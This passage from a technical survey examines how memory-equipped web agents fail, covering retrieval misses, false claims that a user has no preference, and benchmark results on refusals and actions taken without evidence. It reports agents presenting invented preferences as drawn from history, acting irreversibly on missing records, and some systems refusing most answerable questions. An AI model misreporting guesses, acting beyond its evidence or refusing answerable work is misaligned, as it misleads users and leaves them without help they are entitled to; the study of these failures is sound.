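In these January 2026 tests, which used Qwen2.5 models, retrieval misses dominated the failures of the weaker memory systems. They were also the largest class of failure in the stronger systems, but a larger share of those systems' failures came from the agent not using evidence it had.

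A shift of this kind can happen without any agent getting worse at using what it finds. Suppose a search returns the needed record with probability r, and the agent correctly uses a record it receives with probability u. Retrieval misses then spoil a share 1 − r of all tasks, and use failures spoil r(1 − u). The share of failures that come from retrieval misses is

(1 − r) / (1 − ru)

Suppose the agent misuses half of the records it finds (u = 0.5). If the search finds the needed record in half of tasks (r = 0.5), misses account for 67% of the failures. If it finds the record in 90% of tasks (r = 0.9), misses account for only 18%, while use failures grow from 25% to 45% of all tasks because the agent has more found records to misuse. An error breakdown therefore depends heavily on how good the search was.

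In AdaptArena, the search returned a session with the needed preference 71.9% of the time, but the agents behaved in line with the right preference in only 22.5% to 29.8% of tasks. For every 100 tasks given to Gemini-3-Pro, roughly 28 failed at the search, 44 failed between receiving the session and identifying the preference, and 15 failed on the website. This breakdown assumes that the agent never identified a preference without the right session. A stronger interpreter than GPT-5-nano might recover many of the 44.

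The stage where most failures occurred also varied by type of preference. The search returned the right session for 75% of tasks about filtering products, but the agents identified the preference in only 3.3%, often mistaking it for a preference about sorting. For tasks that depended on whether the user saves items to a wishlist or a cart, the search returned the right session only 5% of the time. When it did, the agents identified the preference in 63.3% of cases. Each category has a severe problem at one stage, which averaging the two would make look like a moderate problem at both.

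#### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

Unlike most questions, many tasks do not name the information they need. In Chen and Paracha's example, a wheelchair user asks for a hotel without mentioning the wheelchair. A search for records similar to the request returns hotel preferences but misses the record of the wheelchair, even though it determines which hotels the user can stay in.

Feng and colleagues tested this with Mem0. They took all 722 cases in which the agent passed the recall test but failed the action test, and reran the action test with more help. They first gave the agent the original conversation containing the preference. If it then succeeded, they attributed the original failure to the search. If it failed again, they gave it the preference in a plain sentence. If that worked, they concluded that the agent had been unable to work out the preference from the conversation.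 If it still failed, they concluded that it could not apply the preference even when told it directly.

The table gives the results for each way of revealing the preference. The second column of figures is calculated from their recall rates and case counts.

| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled | Acted on, if recalled | Failures blamed on search | On interpretation | On application |
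|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it outright | 97.7% | 72% | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 30.9% | 46% | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Implied it by behavior | 52.3% | 46% | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| **All 722 cases** | | | **30.7%** | **53.0%** | **16.2%** |

Nearly half of the apparent failures to use a stated preference were search failures. The search found the preference when the user asked about it but missed it when the user asked for something else. Passing a question-answering test is therefore weak evidence that a memory system will find the same preference during a task.

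Mem2ActBench provides a second check. The agents' F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the values they filled in, was 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best search and 53.8 in the oracle condition. The oracle score was still 46 points short of perfect, twice the 23-point gap between search and oracle that Shen and colleagues read as proof that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Memory does not explain all of the remaining loss, because the agents did worst on default values, which appear nowhere in the history.

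#### Stated and implied preferences

The 722 cases also suggest that interpretation becomes the larger problem when users do not state what they like. Web histories consist almost entirely of indirect evidence of preferences. Yang and colleagues measured the difficulty of interpreting it by giving Qwen3.6-27B a user's entire browsing history as text and asking only for the preference that a request depended on. The model did not have to search for anything or operate a website. It was right for 61.9% of single-website requests and 67.0% of those covering several websites.

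A program that chose the user's most frequent action was right only 6.9% of the time on single-website requests, because people mostly click search buttons, menus and cookie banners. Its accuracy rose to 41.4% when Yang and colleagues gave it the relevant sessions, and to 86.0% when they also told it which type of preference to look for. Most of the difficulty lay in deciding which actions revealed a relevant preference.

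All of these users are synthetic. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 5,648 real shopping sessions from a content platform. Models were given the products a shopper had viewed and had to pick the one the shopper bought. They did well when they also received the shopper's last, specific query, such as "oversized long-sleeve". With the shopper's first, vague query, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), they did no better than an older model trained for personalized search. *APeB* attributes this mainly to poor use of the shopping history. That fits the synthetic results, although a vague query also gives any system less information, and a purchase does not always reflect a lasting preference.

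#### What the counts leave out

The 53% figure for interpretation covers only preferences that Mem0 had already recalled once. Feng and colleagues ran 3,000 recall tests across the three conditions. Mem0 failed about 1,190 of them, more than the 722 cases in the breakdown, and Feng and colleagues did not trace the causes of those 1,190 failures. If most of them were write failures or retrieval misses, storage and search would account for a much larger share of all the failures.

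A rerun also shows what would have been enough to repair a failure, which may differ from what went wrong in the original run. Suppose the search missed a conversation containing a user's preference, and the agent would not have understood that conversation anyway. Feng and colleagues' method would classify this as a failure of interpretation and leave the retrieval miss uncounted, because giving the agent the conversation would not have helped.

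Kim and colleagues count retrieval as successful if the expected value appears in a "memory response". If that term means the generator's statement, a record that the search returned but the generator overlooked would count as a retrieval failure. They also have no category for write failures. The benchmark's histories are already records, so the agent never has to turn raw activity into stored entries.

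The failure counts for PACMem come closest to separating all the stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the agent's run with what the search had returned and with the full store. It judged that the agent had adequate records in 62% to 96% of failures across the six models tested. In the remaining failures, the missing record was often in the store. With Gemma-3-27B on past-page tasks, for example, 22% of failures involved a stored record that the search did not return, and 9% involved one that PACMem had never written. These counts rely on one model's judgment and combine single-website tasks with harder ones covering several websites.

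The results suggest that a web agent with reasonably good search fails more tasks because of misinterpretation and mistakes in operating websites than because of retrieval misses. Misses can still be the main cause of failure, as they were on Mem2ActBench, when the search is poor or the request does not resemble the record it needs. The AdaptArena results for filtering and wishlists show that both patterns can occur in one system, so a developer has to diagnose failures individually.

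### Tracing one failure to its cause

An investigator can combine the reruns by Feng and colleagues with the store comparison by Yang and colleagues. This requires the original activity log, a copy of the store from the time of the run, and a list of every query with the records it returned. A later copy of the store may be misleading, because some agents save their own conclusions, including mistaken ones, to memory.

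1. **Inspect the store.** Find the evidence for the preference in the original log, then look for it in the store by reading the records or filtering them by website and date. Do not rely on the agent's own search, which may be the faulty part. If the evidence is in the log but not in the store, there was a write failure. If it is not in the log either, the agent had nothing to find.
2. **Inspect the search results.** If the agent never sent a relevant query, the fault lies in its decision not to look. If it sent one and the record is not among the results, there was a retrieval miss. The record's score and rank show whether the similarity threshold or the top-k cut-off excluded it.
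3. **Rerun the task in the oracle condition.** Replace the search results with the correct record and change nothing else. If the agent still fails, run the task again with the preference in a plain sentence. Success only with the plain sentence points to misinterpretation. Failure with both means that the agent could not apply the preference or could not operate the website.

The third step is worth taking even if the first two have found a fault, because repairing the search helps little if the agent would have ignored the record. If the original results included the correct record but the agent succeeds only in the third step, when it receives that record alone, the other results probably distracted it.

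The first two steps are enough to identify one PersonaTrail failure as a retrieval miss. A user asked for the how-to article they had been reading on July 16 at around 8 p.m. The store contained a record of a wikiHow visit at that time, but the search instead returned a wikiHow visit from November and two visits to a neuroscience article. The agent opened the November page.

In another case, the user asked for a flight search from January 26, and a search of the user's history returned a record with the right time and the exact address of the page. The agent went through the airline's menus and was on the homepage when it ran out of steps. The record had been stored and found, which rules out a write failure and a retrieval miss, but only a rerun could show whether the agent overlooked the address or had trouble with the website.

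A single successful rerun is weak evidence, because models vary from run to run and live websites change. Testers should therefore rerun both the original setup and the oracle condition several times. If the agent succeeds in one of five runs with its own search results but in four of five with the correct record, the record probably made the difference. If it succeeds about half the time either way, the original failure may have had little to do with memory.

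## How an empty search becomes a claim that the user has no such preference

When retrieval misses a user's preference, the agent has no record of it. The agent makes a false absence report only if it then concludes that the user has no such preference. In the baseball run that Kim and colleagues published, the agent took this extra step.

### The sports-team run

The user asks how "my NFL team and my MLB team" are doing in their leagues and when they play this week. The generator identifies the Baltimore Ravens as the football team but finds no baseball team. Several stored records mention the Baltimore Orioles, but none lists them as a favorite. The table traces the baseball question through the log.

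| Step | What the log contains | What the statement is about |
|---|---|---|
| 2, history query | "no explicit mention" of a preferred MLB team in "the provided user histories" | The records the generator received |
| 4 to 6, navigation | Plans and searches that concern only the Ravens | Football |
| **7, reasoning** | **No baseball information "due to lack of user preference"** | **The user** |
| 7, final answer | "no preferred MLB team is identified in your histories" | The whole history |

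The statement in step 2 could be literally true, because it covers only explicit mentions in the records that the generator received, at most 20 of about 2,000. Step 7 omits both limits and changes "not found" to "does not exist". Between the two steps, the agent only searched Bing for the Ravens and opened their page on Fox Sports, so it learned nothing about baseball.

The final answer is worded slightly more carefully than the reasoning before it, because it refers to the histories rather than the user's tastes. It is still wrong, and a user would probably take it to mean that the agent had checked everything. The generator was more careful in step 3 of the same run, where it named Fox Sports as the user's sports website and added that the current histories did not show any others the user might visit.

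In a store of events, the lack of an explicit mention is weak evidence that a user has no preference, because a generator will often find no stated preference there even when the user has strong habits.

The same phrase appears in other Persona2Web runs, with different results. In a run about concert tickets, the generator found no explicit mention of a preferred music genre but added that the user had looked up venues for Kendrick Lamar and SZA, and the agent then searched for concerts by both. In a run about computer monitors, the generator found no explicit mention of a minimum review score. The agent applied a "4 Stars & Up" filter anyway, reasoning that the user "likely wants well-reviewed products". Across these runs, the same kind of finding led variously to a sensible inference, a false report of absence and an invented preference. The concert run went better at this point because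 the generator passed on the indirect evidence along with the negative finding.

### Four results of a lookup

Software engineers have long faced a version of this problem, in which a program treats a missing value as zero. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a written contract for business agents that rules this out. The contract lists the evidence a decision requires, and the system gives each item one of four statuses when the agent looks it up. The table applies these statuses to the baseball team.

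| Result | Song's term | Example | What the agent can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Resolved | The search returns several searches for Orioles tickets | The user seems to follow the Orioles |
| Searched, nothing matched | Empty match | The search runs normally, but no returned record points to a team | This search found no baseball team |
| Search failed | Lookup error | The memory store times out | The agent could not search the history |
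| Record out of date | Stale | The only record of a team is from years ago, before the user moved to another city | The user followed this team at that time |

Under the contract, an agent that lacks a resolved value for any required item must either abstain, withholding the conclusion and saying why, or pass the decision to a responsible person. Either way, it must name the missing item. It may never convert an empty match or a lookup error into a default such as "zero" or "false". Song treats asking for clarification as a separate response, for ambiguous requests. The distinction matters less for a personal web agent, because the user who made the request is usually the person who can settle the matter.

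Song tested the rule on a small program that allocates electrical power between two data centers. The demand was 600 kW, and the second site had 400 kW available. In one test the record for the first site was missing, and in the other it contained a confirmed value of zero. A version of the program with a common coding shortcut replaced the missing value with zero and reported a shortage of 200 kW in both tests. That was correct for the confirmed zero, but the program had no evidence for it when the record was missing. The version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence in the missing-record test and named the site with the missing record. The test didn't use a language model, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't measure how well an agent would follow it.

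The scheme also needs adapting for similarity search, where a query about a baseball team can return 20 records about sport. A model then has to judge whether any of them answers the question, whereas a database lookup for one site either finds its record or does not. In the sports-team run, "empty match" would be the wrong status if the search returned an Orioles record and the generator dismissed it. The log does not include the returned records, so the search may have returned no Orioles record, or the generator may have dismissed one.

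The limits of the search disappeared between steps 2 and 7. Another of Song's rules addresses this by requiring an agent that hands work to another to list verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known limits of the evidence in separate fields. The receiving agent may not turn a hypothesis into a fact without evidence of its own. If the generator and planner had followed this rule, the planner would have received "only the 20 best matches examined" alongside "no team found". The planner could still have ignored that limit, but a program could have checked whether the final answer respected it.

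### When an empty match proves absence

Song has each contract specify whether an empty match counts as a verified negative, depending on what the source covers. For a user's history, an empty match seems to count as one only if the store contains everything the question is about and the search would have returned any matching record.

Some questions meet both conditions. Suppose a user asks whether they bought anything on Amazon in March, and the store receives every order from their only Amazon account. A program can select the purchases by website and date without using similarity. If it finds none, the user bought nothing there in March. That conclusion would not follow if the user had a second account that the store did not cover.

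The question about the baseball team meets neither condition. A similarity search with a top-k cut-off does not examine every record for an answer. Reading all 2,000 records would fix that, but it could show only that the store contains no sign of a team. The user might still have one, because people can follow baseball on television without leaving a trace in their browsing history. An agent can rarely verify that a user lacks a preference, even though it can often verify that a type of record is absent.

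Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define the condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence doesn't contain the queried fact, a negative answer is justified only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E)

that is, when everything the question asks about lies within what the evidence covers. Otherwise the correct answer is "unknown". One of their examples of incomplete evidence is a list of the top 20 results of a keyword search, which is close to what Persona2Web's generator receives.

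### How often models accept an unjustified negative

In August 2026, Min and colleagues tested whether language models respect this condition. They built 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about subjects such as student records, grant rules and drug warnings. The two examples in each pair have the same question and the same listed facts, none of which answers it, and differ only in how the text describes the source.

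One question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Three titles follow, and none contains the phrase. In one version, the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the correct answer is "no". In the other, they come from the "highlights digest", so the correct answer is "unknown". A model that always answers "no" gets half the examples right, as does one that always answers "unknown".

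Min and colleagues ran three models with seven prompts. In the table, the figure before each slash is the share of "unknown" cases in which the model accepted an unjustified negative. The figure after the slash is the share of justified negatives that the model wrongly labeled "unknown".

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
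| Rule stated | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, then a review of the first answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Description of both scopes first | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
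| Description of both scopes, with reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

Stating the rule helped all three models, so leaving it out of the original prompt may have caused part of the original error. Further prompt changes mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. When Qwen reviewed its first answer, for example, it accepted far fewer unjustified negatives but also rejected 42.3% of the justified ones.

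The models had more trouble with partial evidence than with evidence that was complete but covered the wrong scope, such as an index of main-track papers for a question about every track. When given no rule, they accepted a negative for both members of a pair in 57% to 98% of the pairs with partial evidence and 13% to 54% of those with the wrong scope.

The models did worst when only the source's name implied that it was partial. One such name was "activity feed", which fairly describes a browsing history. Given an activity feed and no rule, Qwen correctly answered "unknown" in 17.9% of cases, Claude Haiku in 11.5% and Gemma in none.

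Min and colleagues found a similar weakness with titles from real conference proceedings. When the prompt contained only some of the titles and no rule, Claude Haiku correctly answered "unknown" 20.3% of the time, Gemma 0.8%, and Qwen 73.7%. But Qwen also answered "unknown" for about two thirds of the complete lists, so its answers depended little on whether the list was complete.

Two of the prompts required the model to describe the scope of the question and what the evidence covered before giving a judgment. With the simpler prompt, the model's first mistake was most often in its description of the evidence (45% to 72% of wrong answers). The sports-team run contains the same kind of mistake, because its final answer treats a few retrieved records as the user's whole history.

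All three are small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may do better. But an agent's task may be harder than this test, because every test example included some description of the source, whereas a list of retrieved records may not be labeled as a selection.

### How likely a record is after an empty search

Most searches of a user's history can't verify that a record is absent, but an empty result is still somewhat informative. How informative it is depends on how likely a record was to exist before the search and how good the search is.

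Let p be the probability, before the search, that the store contains a record that answers the query. Let r be the probability that the agent finds the record if it exists, which requires the search to return it and the generator to recognize it. Assume also that the agent never "finds" a record that doesn't exist. The agent can then end up with nothing in two ways:

- the record exists and the agent misses it, with probability p(1 − r)
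- no such record exists, with probability 1 − p

The probability that a record exists although the agent found nothing is the share of the total that comes from misses:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a record exists before the search (p = 0.9), and the search finds existing records 80% of the time (r = 0.8). After an empty search, the chance that the record exists is 0.18 / 0.28, or 64%, so it is still more likely to exist than not. With r = 0.98, the chance falls to 15%.

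| Chance of a record before the search (p) | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | **64%** | **15%** |
| 0.5 | 29% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |

An agent that ignores p will treat every row of the table alike, yet the user's request often contains evidence about p. Someone who says "my MLB team" has told the agent that they have one. A fan with a year of browsing history has probably looked up a score or a ticket, though the store may still have no record of the team. If there is a 98% chance that the user has a team and a 92% chance that a fan's history mentions it, p is about 0.9. By contrast, a request for "a good hotel" gives no reason to think that the user has a stored preference about pillows.

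"Due to lack of user preference" was a poor conclusion to draw from the baseball query, even without knowledge of the Orioles records, because the request itself contradicted it. Suppose there is a 90% chance, before the search, that a relevant record exists (p = 0.9). The agent would then need to find existing records more than 99.4% of the time to bring the chance that an empty search missed one below 5%.

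Measured search performance is well below that. In *MOSAIC*, Tsang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on synthetic conversation histories containing text, images, video and audio. Their embedding search found 82.8% of the facts needed to answer a question with 20 items returned and 87.1% with 50. If we use those figures as r and set p = 0.9, the chance that a record exists after an empty search is 61% with 20 items and 54% with 50, so in both cases it is more likely that the search missed a record than that none exists.

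These are rough guides because recall is averaged over easy and hard queries, and the value of r for a particular query is unknown when the agent runs it. If several records would each answer the query, r is the chance of finding at least one of them.

### Inventing an answer when nothing is stored

An agent that always assumes a record exists, as the formula might suggest it should, and keeps searching rather than report an empty result may make something up when there is no record. This happened in the run with the four-star filter. A developer who wants to reduce false reports of absence therefore has to measure invented answers as well.

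MOSAIC measures both. It has 784 questions that can be answered from the history and 139 for which Tsang and colleagues removed the necessary evidence. The systems were instructed to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved evidence was insufficient. The table shows five of the twelve setups tested in October 2026. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit.

| System | Answer score when the evidence exists | Refused although the evidence exists | Refused when the evidence is missing |
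|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS, basic captions | 0.243 | 64.9% | 88.5% |
| MemoryOS, richer captions | 0.255 | 61.4% | 89.2% |
| A-MEM, basic captions | 0.623 | 17.3% | 71.9% |
| Single search of original media, Gemini 3.5 | 0.687 | 2.2% | 49.6% |
| Repeated searches of original media, MiMo-V2.5 | 0.732 | 1.8% | 41.0% |

MemoryOS, a system that organizes stored conversations in layers, refused nearly 90% of the questions it should have refused, but also more than 60% of those it could have answered. The system that was best at answering made the opposite error, replying to 59% of the questions for which the history held no evidence.

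MemoryOS's refusals seem to depend a great deal on how it organizes and retrieves its records, and lost information does not fully explain them. Text captions leave out some of what an image or a voice recording conveys, so some evidence may have been missing from its store. But A-MEM worked from the same basic captions, with the same model writing the answers, and wrongly refused only 17.3%.

Which system makes fewer of these errors depends on how often the store has the answer. The figures below are for 100 requests, based on the rates for MemoryOS with richer captions and for the repeated-search system.

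| Requests with stored evidence | System | Wrong refusals | Answers without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | MemoryOS | 55 | 1 |
| 90 of 100 | Repeated searches | 2 | 6 |
| 10 of 100 | MemoryOS | 6 | 10 |
| 10 of 100 | Repeated searches | 0 | 53 |

When users refer to "my team" or "my usual seat", their history probably contains evidence for most requests, which favors the system that is more willing to answer. But the counts weight both errors equally, and a user may prefer several unnecessary questions to one non-refundable booking based on an invented preference.

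These MOSAIC rates are limited evidence about web agents for two reasons. First, the unanswerable questions are worded somewhat differently from the others, and a simple classifier could often identify them from their text alone. A system may therefore refuse some of them because of their wording rather than because it noticed that evidence was missing. Second, a wrong refusal in MOSAIC is a failure to answer, and "I don't know" is a weaker statement than "you have no preferred team". The refusal becomes a false report of absence only if the agent presents it as a fact about the history or the user.

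### Refusing is different from noticing a contradiction

A system can look trustworthy because it refuses every question about something the user never mentioned. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this ability with the ability to correct a question's false assumption when the history contradicts it. For example, a user might ask about their job as a teacher when the history shows they are a nurse.

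In these June 2026 tests, Mem0 declined to answer 99.3% of the questions about facts that never came up. It also declined 82.5% of the questions with a false assumption and corrected the assumption in only 14.6%. It rarely made anything up in either case. But when the history contradicted a question's assumption, Mem0 often responded as if the history had no relevant evidence, so its 99.3% refusal rate doesn't show much about whether it can distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

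Other systems in the table did well on both kinds of question, including one that searched by keyword and one that had the entire visible history in its prompt.

| System | Handled unmentioned facts correctly | Corrected false assumptions | Declined to answer questions with false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 99.3% | 14.6% | 82.5% |
| A-MEM | 97.4% | 20.1% | 78.3% |
| BM25 keyword search | 96.6% | 76.7% | 20.3% |
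| Gemini-3-Flash, whole history | 96.0% | 79.8% | 15.2% |

A system can evidently achieve a high rate of correct refusals without ignoring the evidence it has, so the trade-off in MOSAIC looks less like a fixed limit, although the two benchmarks use different kinds of questions. The systems in MemTrace were also far from reliable on ordinary questions. Near the end of the histories, BM25 answered 32.0% of them correctly and Mem0 23.1%.

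Mem0, A-MEM and the BM25 system all used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so that model's general caution can't explain the differences between them. Long and colleagues believe that the relevant memory was available but the systems failed to use it to make a correction. They also found that the result depended on how a system presents its memories to the answering model. A newer model might make better use of the same memories.

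### Confident answers from an accurate system

A more accurate system is not necessarily better at judging when to abstain. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) generated nine-week histories of chats and emails for six fictional users. Because a script specified every fact before a language model wrote the text, Spencer knew what each history contained. In July 2026, Spencer tested each system on 108 questions at several points in the histories and repeated each test three times, for 972 answers per system. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the answers.

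The most accurate memory system was Spencer's own layered design, which combines a full store with a shorter summary and a search for each question. It was right 86.4% of the time. Of its 132 errors, 124 (93.9%) were specific false answers and 8 were abstentions. An embedding search made more errors (263), but a smaller share of them were specific false answers (165, or 62.7%).

These percentages are of the errors only. Across all 972 answers, the layered system gave fewer false answers than the embedding search, 12.8% compared with 17.0%. A user would get a false answer less often with the layered system, but would have less warning that a given answer might be wrong.

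Spencer had a model from a different company regrade all the answers. Specific false answers fell to 85.4% of the layered system's errors but barely changed as a share of the embedding search's errors, at 62.5%. The layered system's advantage across all answers largely disappeared, because the stricter grader marked about 23% to 24% of every memory system's answers as false. The finding that the layered system seldom abstains when wrong is therefore more secure than the finding that it gives fewer false answers overall.

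Spencer proposes a check that would stop a system from asserting a claim without suitable evidence. The check would reject claims supported only by someone other than the user, which guards against false statements planted in emails but can also produce false reports of absence. While preparing the benchmark, Spencer gave a model the complete text and 220 questions, and removed the five it failed to answer correctly. The model had declined to assert facts that appeared only in messages from other people, such as an email from a relative. An agent that reported "no record" in such a case would be wrong even if its search had found the evidence.

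## What the agent does after finding nothing

Suppose an agent needs to know a user's usual hotel budget, and its search of the history turns up nothing useful. It has four main options:

- It can leave out that part of the task, for example by listing hotels without regard to price. The user gets less than they asked for.
- It can fill in a generic value, such as $150 a night. The task gets done, but perhaps not as the user wanted.
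- It can search the history again. This takes time and may turn up a misleading record.
- It can ask the user. This interrupts the user, and the task stalls if nobody answers.

An agent can also combine these responses, for instance by filling in a value and asking the user about it. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that flag their assumptions from agents that treat an unsupported value as established. If the agent flags its guess of $150, the user knows what to correct.

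### Leaving part of the task out

In the sports-team run, the agent left out the baseball results and told the user it had found no team. The explanation was wrong, but the gap was easy to see, and the user could have filled it with one word.

An omission is harder to notice when the missing detail would only have narrowed the results. If an agent overlooks a user's budget, the user still gets an ordinary list of hotels. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) documents a related problem, in which a stored preference such as "keep it brief" leads an assistant to drop critical information. In its tests, which covered five models and 100 scenarios, users got no sign of most omissions. The cause there is a stored preference rather than a failed search, but the user has the same trouble spotting what is missing from an answer that looks complete.

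### Filling in a generic value

Without history, both agents that Kim and colleagues tested failed every request, AgentOccam by guessing and Browser-Use by stopping to ask. But AgentOccam did much better on intent satisfaction, a score for finishing the task whether or not the result suits the user. With four of the five models, it scored 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.23 to 0.28 for Browser-Use. A developer who measured only task completion would prefer the agent that guessed. The comparison also puts Browser-Use at a disadvantage, because the benchmark had no user to answer its questions.

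An agent may guess even when it has access to the history. In the monitor run, the agent added a four-star filter, a plausible guess that may have hidden cheaper monitors the user would have accepted. Its closing summary also listed "well-reviewed" among the specifications that did come from the history, without marking it as a guess. Kim and colleagues often saw this error with rating and price thresholds, where agents assume that everyone wants higher ratings and lower prices. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit in failed runs by DeepSeek models, which often picked popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user.

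Sometimes the agent does not realize it has a choice to make. Ning and colleagues sorted failed runs by two phone agents, distinguishing a "silent guess", where the agent notices the gap and fills it without asking, from a "silent default", where it never notices the gap. In one silent default, an agent booking a round trip left the app's pre-filled travel dates unchanged. Telling the agent never to guess would probably not prevent this, because it does not recognize the dates as a guess.

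### Going ahead without a record it needs

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, measured how often agents act when a decisive record is missing. They took 43 tasks that each called for one consequential action, such as issuing a refund, and made one necessary record unavailable. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted in 84% to 98% of runs when they could get the record, and in 47% to 53% when they could not.

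Lin and colleagues then changed the setting while keeping the record unavailable. The table shows how many of the 43 runs ended in action.

| Change to the setting | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Agent receives the relevant tool results as a package | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Requester claims to have checked the record and found it satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Request is urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 (of 42) |
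| Prompt warns that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

Only the requester's claim clearly made all three agents act less often. The package had a clear effect only on Qwen, and the effects of urgency and the warning were too small to distinguish from chance. But with 43 tasks, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

Reassurance made the agents more cautious, which seems odd. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the evidence than to missing evidence alone. In 22 of the tasks, they also altered a record so that it ruled out the action. This cut the action rate by 55 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37 to 45 points for withholding a record, although the two ranges cover different sets of tasks.

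In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, it tried to look the record up by calling the affected tool. Agents called that tool more often than when the record was available. It is unclear from the logs whether they saw that the record was missing before they acted. When Lin and colleagues added irrelevant records to the package, agents made about one more lookup per run, but there was no clear change in how often they acted. So more searching is weak evidence that an agent is being careful.

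Agents can also give up too early. On other tasks, the correct response was to investigate fully and then take no action. Across ten combinations of model and agent software, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of cases. These tasks involved business, healthcare and smart-home records, so the rates may differ for a personal browsing history.

### Searching again

The agent in the cruise run queried the history six times and learned the user's price range of $30 to $70 only after naming the attributes it needed. Kim and colleagues classify the run as redundant history access, but one nearly repeated query was useful. The second query about the itinerary turned up the new detail that the earlier excursion was a sightseeing tour by coach, and the agent later filtered for tours of that type.

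The agent found the right budget in six lookups but then applied the wrong price filters. It chose "$50–$99.99" and "$100 or more", which excluded suitable excursions under $50 and included many that cost too much.

The earlier formula shows how much another search can help. In the case where an empty search left a 64% chance that the record exists, a reworded search that finds half of the records the first one missed would have a 32% chance of finding it. If the second search also fails, the chance that the record exists falls to 47%. If the second search misses exactly the same records as the first, the chance stays at 64%.

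Searching can also make an answer worse. In a May 2026 test, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six models difficult factual questions from an existing benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. The models first answered from memory. They then answered with a search tool, but the collection it searched no longer contained any document that supported the correct answer. Each model's score is the percentage of questions it got right at least once in four attempts.

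| Model | No search | Search with supporting evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| **Average** | **26.1** | **6.2** |

When the search found no support, misleading documents seem to have led the models away from correct answers, though the models could have used their existing knowledge. After a failed search, they often only rephrased the previous query.

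Part of this loss does not apply to a user's history, because a model has no prior knowledge of a stranger's hotel budget to abandon. But a history contains many near-matches. The last query in the cruise run returned one, the search for family activities in East Nashville. An agent that keeps searching until something turns up may use a record like that.

### Asking the user

An agent has to notice that something is missing before it can ask a useful question. Chen and colleagues tested this with invented users of delivery, shopping and travel services. One user drinks high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon, and asks the agent to order a coffee for a meeting on the 26th. The history contains the preference, but the request does not give the meeting time, so the agent has to ask.

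Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalization tasks and 27.4 on tasks like this one. DeepSeek models fell from 44.1 to 27.8 and GLM models from 36.4 to 19.3. These results are from May 2026, and newer models have come out since. The drop also makes the gap look harder to notice than it is, because an agent cannot know that the time matters until it has found the caffeine preference.

#### What the search result reveals

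Whether an agent has reason to ask depends partly on what its tools show. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for this. An agent may act only if each assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions:

- the agent has seen that the assumption holds
- the user has settled it in answer to a question
- the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone

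In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match that name. The researchers varied what the search returned. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models as of October 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents took the irreversible action across 16 tasks of this kind.

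| Search result | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Only one record exists | 80% | 96% to 100% |
| Two exist, first one returned | 79% | 93% to 100% |
| First one returned, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| First one returned, limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% to 81% |
| First one returned, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both returned | 20% | 0% |

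If a search returns the same output whether one record matches or two, even an agent with a better model cannot tell the cases apart, and so cannot be more cautious when two match.

Persona2Web's memory search has a similar weakness, since it returns the best matches without indicating what it left out. Adding a note such as "other records may match" to every result might make a current model more careful, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the note also kept the newest models from acting when only one record existed. An agent that sees it after every lookup could end up questioning the user constantly. A count or a full list of matches lets the agent act without asking unless the request is ambiguous.

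#### Which question to ask, and when

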